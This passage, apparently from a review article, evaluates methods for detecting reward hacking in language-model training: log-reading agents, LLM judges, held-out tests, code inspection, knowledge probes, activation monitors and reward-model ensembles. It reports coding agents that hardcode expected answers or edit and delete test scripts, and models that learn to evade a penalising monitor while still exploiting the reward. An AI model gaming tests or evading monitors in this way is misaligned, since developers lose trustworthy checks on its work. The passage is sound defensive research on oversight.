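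The log-reading agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across six runs, but the slow format run accounted for 82 of the 120 total steps of error. The agent's estimate for that run, step 383, was still within the stated range of 301 to 443. Its estimates for the other five runs were off by 4 to 16 steps.

The first two rows use the same language model, so the difference between them should reflect the agent's tools and search procedure. However, the agent's whole advantage over Claude Code comes from the lexical run on instructions, where Claude Code was 104 steps late. Over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer, with a total error of 94 steps compared with the agent's 104.

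The fixed monitor missed all three runs on health questions. It evaluates each step separately, and a friendly closing phrase looks harmless in any single answer. The phrase is suspicious only because it spreads from a few answers to most of them. The monitor's estimates for the same run also varied more across repeated tests, with a standard deviation of about 160 steps, compared with 8 for the log-reading agent.

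The log-reading agent gave no early warning, because it read the complete log, including everything after the onset. When Wang and colleagues allowed it only a few tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the exploit was obvious. Live use would probably be harder, because the log would end at the current step and the agent could not check whether a small rise continued. Its estimate of the onset would still help a developer choose which saved version to restore.

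The test also cannot measure a false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained an exploit. The two CHERRL runs without one would have been an obvious place to start. The agent also sometimes described the exploit wrongly. In the run that rewarded friendly phrases, it reported padding with commentary about the answer, so a developer would need to read its evidence before changing the reward. The planted features were also fairly easy to see. Five of the researchers labelled 120 answers without knowing the training step, and any two of them gave the same label 85% of the time. An agent would have much less to count if the exploit were a subtle factual error.

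### Checking finished solutions

In programming, a developer can examine each solution separately. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents, running models from 2025, 154 hard problems in a folder that also contained the tests and the script that runs them. An agent could therefore write the expected answers into its code or edit the tests. The researchers compared three detectors:

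- Held-out tests: a solution is suspect if it passes the visible tests but fails any of up to ten hidden ones.
- File-edit checks: any change to the test files, including deletion, raises a flag.
- Language-model judges: a model reads the problem and the final code, and classifies the solution as an exploit, a partial shortcut or a legitimate attempt.

A person then reviewed the flagged solutions. Nobody reviewed all the unflagged ones, so an exploit that escaped every detector would count as legitimate.

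Gabor and colleagues found the judges highly effective. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the GPT-5 judge missed no known exploit and raised one false alarm, and two other judges made no errors. But the paper gives only 12 true exploits among 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code (its breakdown by agent adds up to 11), and only four of these were on clear problems. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still have a 6% chance of catching all four.

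The other seven cases came from nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some correct answers or contradict the specification. The GPT-5 judge missed two exploits and raised two false alarms there, but Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of its errors on these problems defensible.

The false-alarm rate on clear problems, one in 286, is the more useful figure for a monitor that looks for rare exploits. At that rate, if 1% of solutions used an exploit, about a quarter of the flags would be false.

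Held-out tests flagged nine solutions to the clear problems across all three agents. Two were exploits, three were partial shortcuts and four were legitimate solutions that failed one hidden test, for example by missing an edge case. The tests missed three other exploits. Two of these also failed the visible tests, and in the third the agent had edited the test script although its solution was correct. Cheating gained nothing in these three cases, so selection on the visible score would not have favoured them. Missing them therefore matters less for monitoring a population than for counting every attempt to cheat.

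Three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts also passed the hidden tests, which came from the same collection as the visible tests and shared their gaps. The file-edit check caught the edited script, but it also flagged six cases in which Gemini had solved the problem correctly and then deleted the test script.

All three methods check finished work, and the study does not measure change over time, so it doesn't show how early they would detect a problem. A developer who ran such a check on a sample from every generation could use the sample sizes from epidemiology to work out how early it would detect an exploit.

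### Inspecting candidates before they reproduce

An evolutionary search can use a similar check to decide which programs become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper in which one coding agent writes each candidate program and a second reads its code. If the second agent judges that the program exploits the evaluator, the program cannot become a parent.

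In the takeover formula, if the inspector independently catches a fraction c of an exploit's carriers, the exploit's reproductive advantage falls from w to w(1 − c). An exploit with w = 2 therefore dies out if the inspector catches more than half of its carriers. In practice the inspector's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it will probably pass a copy of a program it has already passed.

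Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii. Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens. The inspector was always the smaller model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini. When the larger GPT-5.2-codex wrote the programs, the inspector flagged 7.8% of candidates in one setting and 16.6% in another where the agents could also look up earlier attempts. The lower rate is about one candidate in 13, compared with one exploit in about 1,800 rewrites in the search for cache policies. Coding agents that can read and run the evaluator may therefore find exploits much more often. But the paper reports no human check of the flags, so some may be false alarms.

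The inspector flagged none of the programs that the smaller model wrote. The same model wrote and inspected these programs, so it might have missed its own exploits. That is less likely given the runs without inspection, where the smaller model's highest scores were about 2.636, close to the best known result, while the larger model's exceeded ten billion.

A simple calculation would have caught those scores. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum of 26 radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers discarded scores above 3 when they reported results, but not during the search. A program that reached 2.7 by cheating would have passed either check, so catching it would have required an inspector.

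The paper says inspection improved the larger model's search, but its results table doesn't support this. Excluding impossible scores, the larger model's best score without inspection was 2.636 in both settings, and with inspection it was 2.636 in one and 2.631 in the other. The smaller model did worse with inspection in both settings. Inspection also used up tokens, so the larger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

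It is less clear why the search still found good solutions when its parents included exploits with extremely high scores. The selection rule may have helped, since it drew 30% of parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs. With two runs per condition, small differences in the best score could also be due to chance. The experiment shows how to act on an alarm before an exploit is copied, but does not yet show that doing so improves the search.

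### Asking a model about known exploits

A model may be able to recognise an exploit before using it often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether this recognition gives early warning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. They used the complete tests as the reference measure.

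At each saved checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed collection of programs that passed the incomplete tests but almost entirely failed the complete ones. They asked it three things about each program:

1. Does it solve the problem?
2. Will the incomplete tests accept it?
3. If it passes without solving the problem, how?

Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three replies earned at least 4.

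The probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained exploitation began near step 164. Exploitation counted as sustained when it appeared in at least 25% of the model's own answers at two checks in a row. Beigi and colleagues describe the 0.35 threshold as descriptive, meaning that they chose it after seeing the curves and did not set it in advance as an alarm level. They report that the order of events is the same for nearby thresholds.

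The lead also depends on the definition of the onset. The share of answers that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%. If the onset is that peak, the alarm came about 24 steps too late. Partial solutions explain part of the early decline, since they became more common before outright exploits did, but they don't count towards the 25%.

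The probe score helps predict later exploitation even when the current rate is known. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers used an exploit, the average rate 20 steps later was 5% if the probe score was low and 37% if it was high. A rise from 5% to 37% in 20 steps means the odds grow by about 13% per step, slightly faster than in the lexical run on health questions in CHERRL. Checkpoints that already had a rate of 15% to 30% but a low probe score reached only 25%.

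But any measure that rises steadily during training will tend to be higher shortly before an exploit spreads. The comparison controls for the current rate but not for the training step, so it doesn't show that the probe predicts the spread better than the step number does.

Two other experiments suggest that the score does more than track how long training has run. When Beigi and colleagues switched to random rewards at step 180, the score fell back towards 0.15, which they describe as the honest baseline, even though training continued. They also found directions in the network's activity corresponding to the three kinds of knowledge. Removing these directions lowered the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points, more than any control intervention did, while accuracy on separate coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%.

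These directions detected each kind of knowledge in the network's activity four to seven steps before it appeared in the model's replies to the questions. However, the researchers computed the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation had set in, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer would not have them in time during a first training run. They might work in a later run, since directions still worked fairly well on a type of exploit that was left out when they were computed.

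Reading the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems would have missed about a third of the exploit knowledge that the questions revealed.

Beigi and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and one of their experiments shows how hard it would be to define one. When they replaced the faulty reward with the complete tests, exploitation fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the probe score stayed near 0.73, so the alarm would have stayed on after the developer fixed the problem. The score still carried information, because when the faulty reward returned, sustained exploitation came back within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The probe measures whether the model knows how to exploit a test, which can differ greatly from how often it does so.

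The main practical limit is that the questions require examples of programs that pass the faulty tests and fail the correct ones. A developer who has such examples already knows about the loophole and could repair it. The probe is most useful where repair is impractical, or if it also responds to loopholes nobody has found. The experiments on left-out exploits only partly test whether it does.

### Unfamiliar behaviour and hidden states

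Other methods look for anything unusual and need no examples of exploits. Pan and colleagues, who found abrupt transitions in their simulated tasks, proposed an anomaly-detection task in which a detector compares the behaviour of a trusted policy and an unknown one to determine whether the unknown one is misaligned. It could compare how often the two policies choose each action in the same traffic situations, which would distinguish a car that stops on the ramp from one that merges. The task compares separately trained policies, so it doesn't measure how much advance warning a detector gives.

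InfoRM (Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's internal representations to look for unusual answers. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its latent representation, before computing a score. InfoRM's Cluster Separation Index measures how far the representations of answers from the model in training have moved from those of the starting model's answers. Beigi and colleagues classify InfoRM as a method for diagnosing the reward model, whereas their own probe examines the model being trained.

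Flagging unusual answers suits the extremal form of Goodhart's law, where answers leave the familiar range. But successful training also makes answers unusual, so a developer has to know how far answers shift in a healthy run before choosing a threshold. Exploits within the familiar range are harder to spot. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes every answer, so few of the selected answers will be outliers individually, even if selection has shifted the group as a whole.

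*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the hidden states of the model being trained, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Two answers with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and this difference grew in deeper layers. Answers with similar hidden states also received similar rewards.

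They used this finding to improve the reward model rather than to raise an alarm, so they report no lead time or false-alarm rate. Their method passes the hidden states to the reward model and updates a small part of that model at every training step. It improved the win rate against a reference model by 5 to 8 percentage points on a dialogue benchmark.

The updates also use no new human judgments. The method takes the highest- and lowest-reward answers from each group and trains the reward model to prefer the former. If the highest-reward answer is an exploit, the update reinforces the reward model's mistake. The hidden states track both the reward and human preference, so they can't show by themselves when the two have diverged.

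Developers can also monitor a model while it generates a single answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that internal activity often reveals an exploit while the visible text still looks harmless or ambiguous. A developer could use this warning to stop the answer before it is complete, but not to predict how many training steps remain before the exploit becomes common.

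### Disagreement among reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning. This works if the models have different errors, because an answer that exploits an error in one will get an ordinary score from the others. Huang and colleagues cite earlier methods that lower the reward for answers whose score is uncertain.

Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error that all the models share and an error of its own, with independent normal distributions and variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A developer who has five such models chooses the best of 100 answers:

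| Selection by | Winner's true quality | Shared error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.77 | 0.89 | Other models score the winner 0.89 lower |
| Average of all five | 1.98 | 0.99 | Same as for a random answer |

When one of the five models makes the selection, comparing its scores with those of the other four reveals the error specific to that model. Selecting on the average of all five finds a better answer but removes this warning, because the average is independent of how widely the models disagree when their errors are normally distributed. Disagreement doesn't reveal the error the models share in either case, since that error raises all five scores equally. A developer who wants a warning should keep at least one model out of the selection, as Renz and colleagues did with their control scores.

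Models are likely to share errors when they learn from the same preference data or start from the same network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of reward hacking that updating the evaluator during training often leaves it with the same blind spots as the model instead of eliminating them.

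Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured how far different language models used as judges share such errors. When they trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. A vote among these four judges would therefore have given much less protection than a vote among four judges whose errors were independent. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have led to fewer shared errors.

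### When the alarm becomes part of the reward

As with reference measures, the main objection to these monitors is that using them in training or selection makes them targets. Wong and colleagues trained a small open model and penalised answers that a monitor flagged. The model often learned to evade the monitor while still exploiting the reward, even when the monitor had been highly accurate before training.

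They conclude that no intervention fully removed exploitation without somewhat reducing task performance. Their best judge-based design came close to an exception on medical questions, where it lowered exploitation to the level of a model trained without the loophole and did not hurt performance. Some exploitation probably remained, since the untrained model already agreed with some patients' wrong suggestions.

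Inspection in Vesper carries the same risk, because only programs that pass the inspector become parents. A developer can reduce the risk by using an alarm to repair the evaluator, as Poudel and colleagues did, and by keeping a second monitor that does not affect rewards or the choice of parents.

The table compares the methods that have been tested as monitors, along with SimHack's forecasts and the rule of stopping after two falls.

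| Method | Signal | Setting | Lead time | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent (Wang and colleagues) | Answers and rewards over time | Six runs with planted biases | None; locates the onset afterwards, with an average error of 20 steps | Not measured | About $0.05 per run |
| GPT-5 judge (Gabor and colleagues) | Finished code | 308 programming solutions | Not measured | 1 in 286 on clear problems, 2 in 11 on ambiguous ones | One model call per solution |
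| Held-out tests (Gabor and colleagues) | Hidden test results | 435 solutions to clear problems | Not measured | About 1% of legitimate solutions | Extra tests |
| File-edit check (Gabor and colleagues) | Changes to test files | Same experiment | Not measured | 6 of 7 flags | Very low |
| Inspection before reproduction (Ishibashi and colleagues) | Candidate's code | Circle packing | Acts before copying | Not measured | About a quarter fewer candidates |
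| Questions about exploits (Beigi and colleagues) | Model's replies | Programming with three loopholes | 40 steps before sustained exploitation, but 24 after the reference measure peaked | No rate given | Known exploits, and two judges at each check |
| Directions in network activity (Beigi and colleagues) | Internal activity | Same experiment | 4 to 7 steps earlier than the questions, for each kind of knowledge | No rate given | Labelled examples from a late checkpoint |
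| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | Behaviour rates from earlier, smaller runs | Programming with planted loopholes | Forecast before training, with an average error of 11% | Not applicable | About 133 GPU-hours |
| Two-fall rule | Held-out score | Simulated training curves | None; acts after the peak | About 2% of healthy reinforcement-learning runs, but 77% of flat runs with ten readings | A held-out evaluation at each reading |
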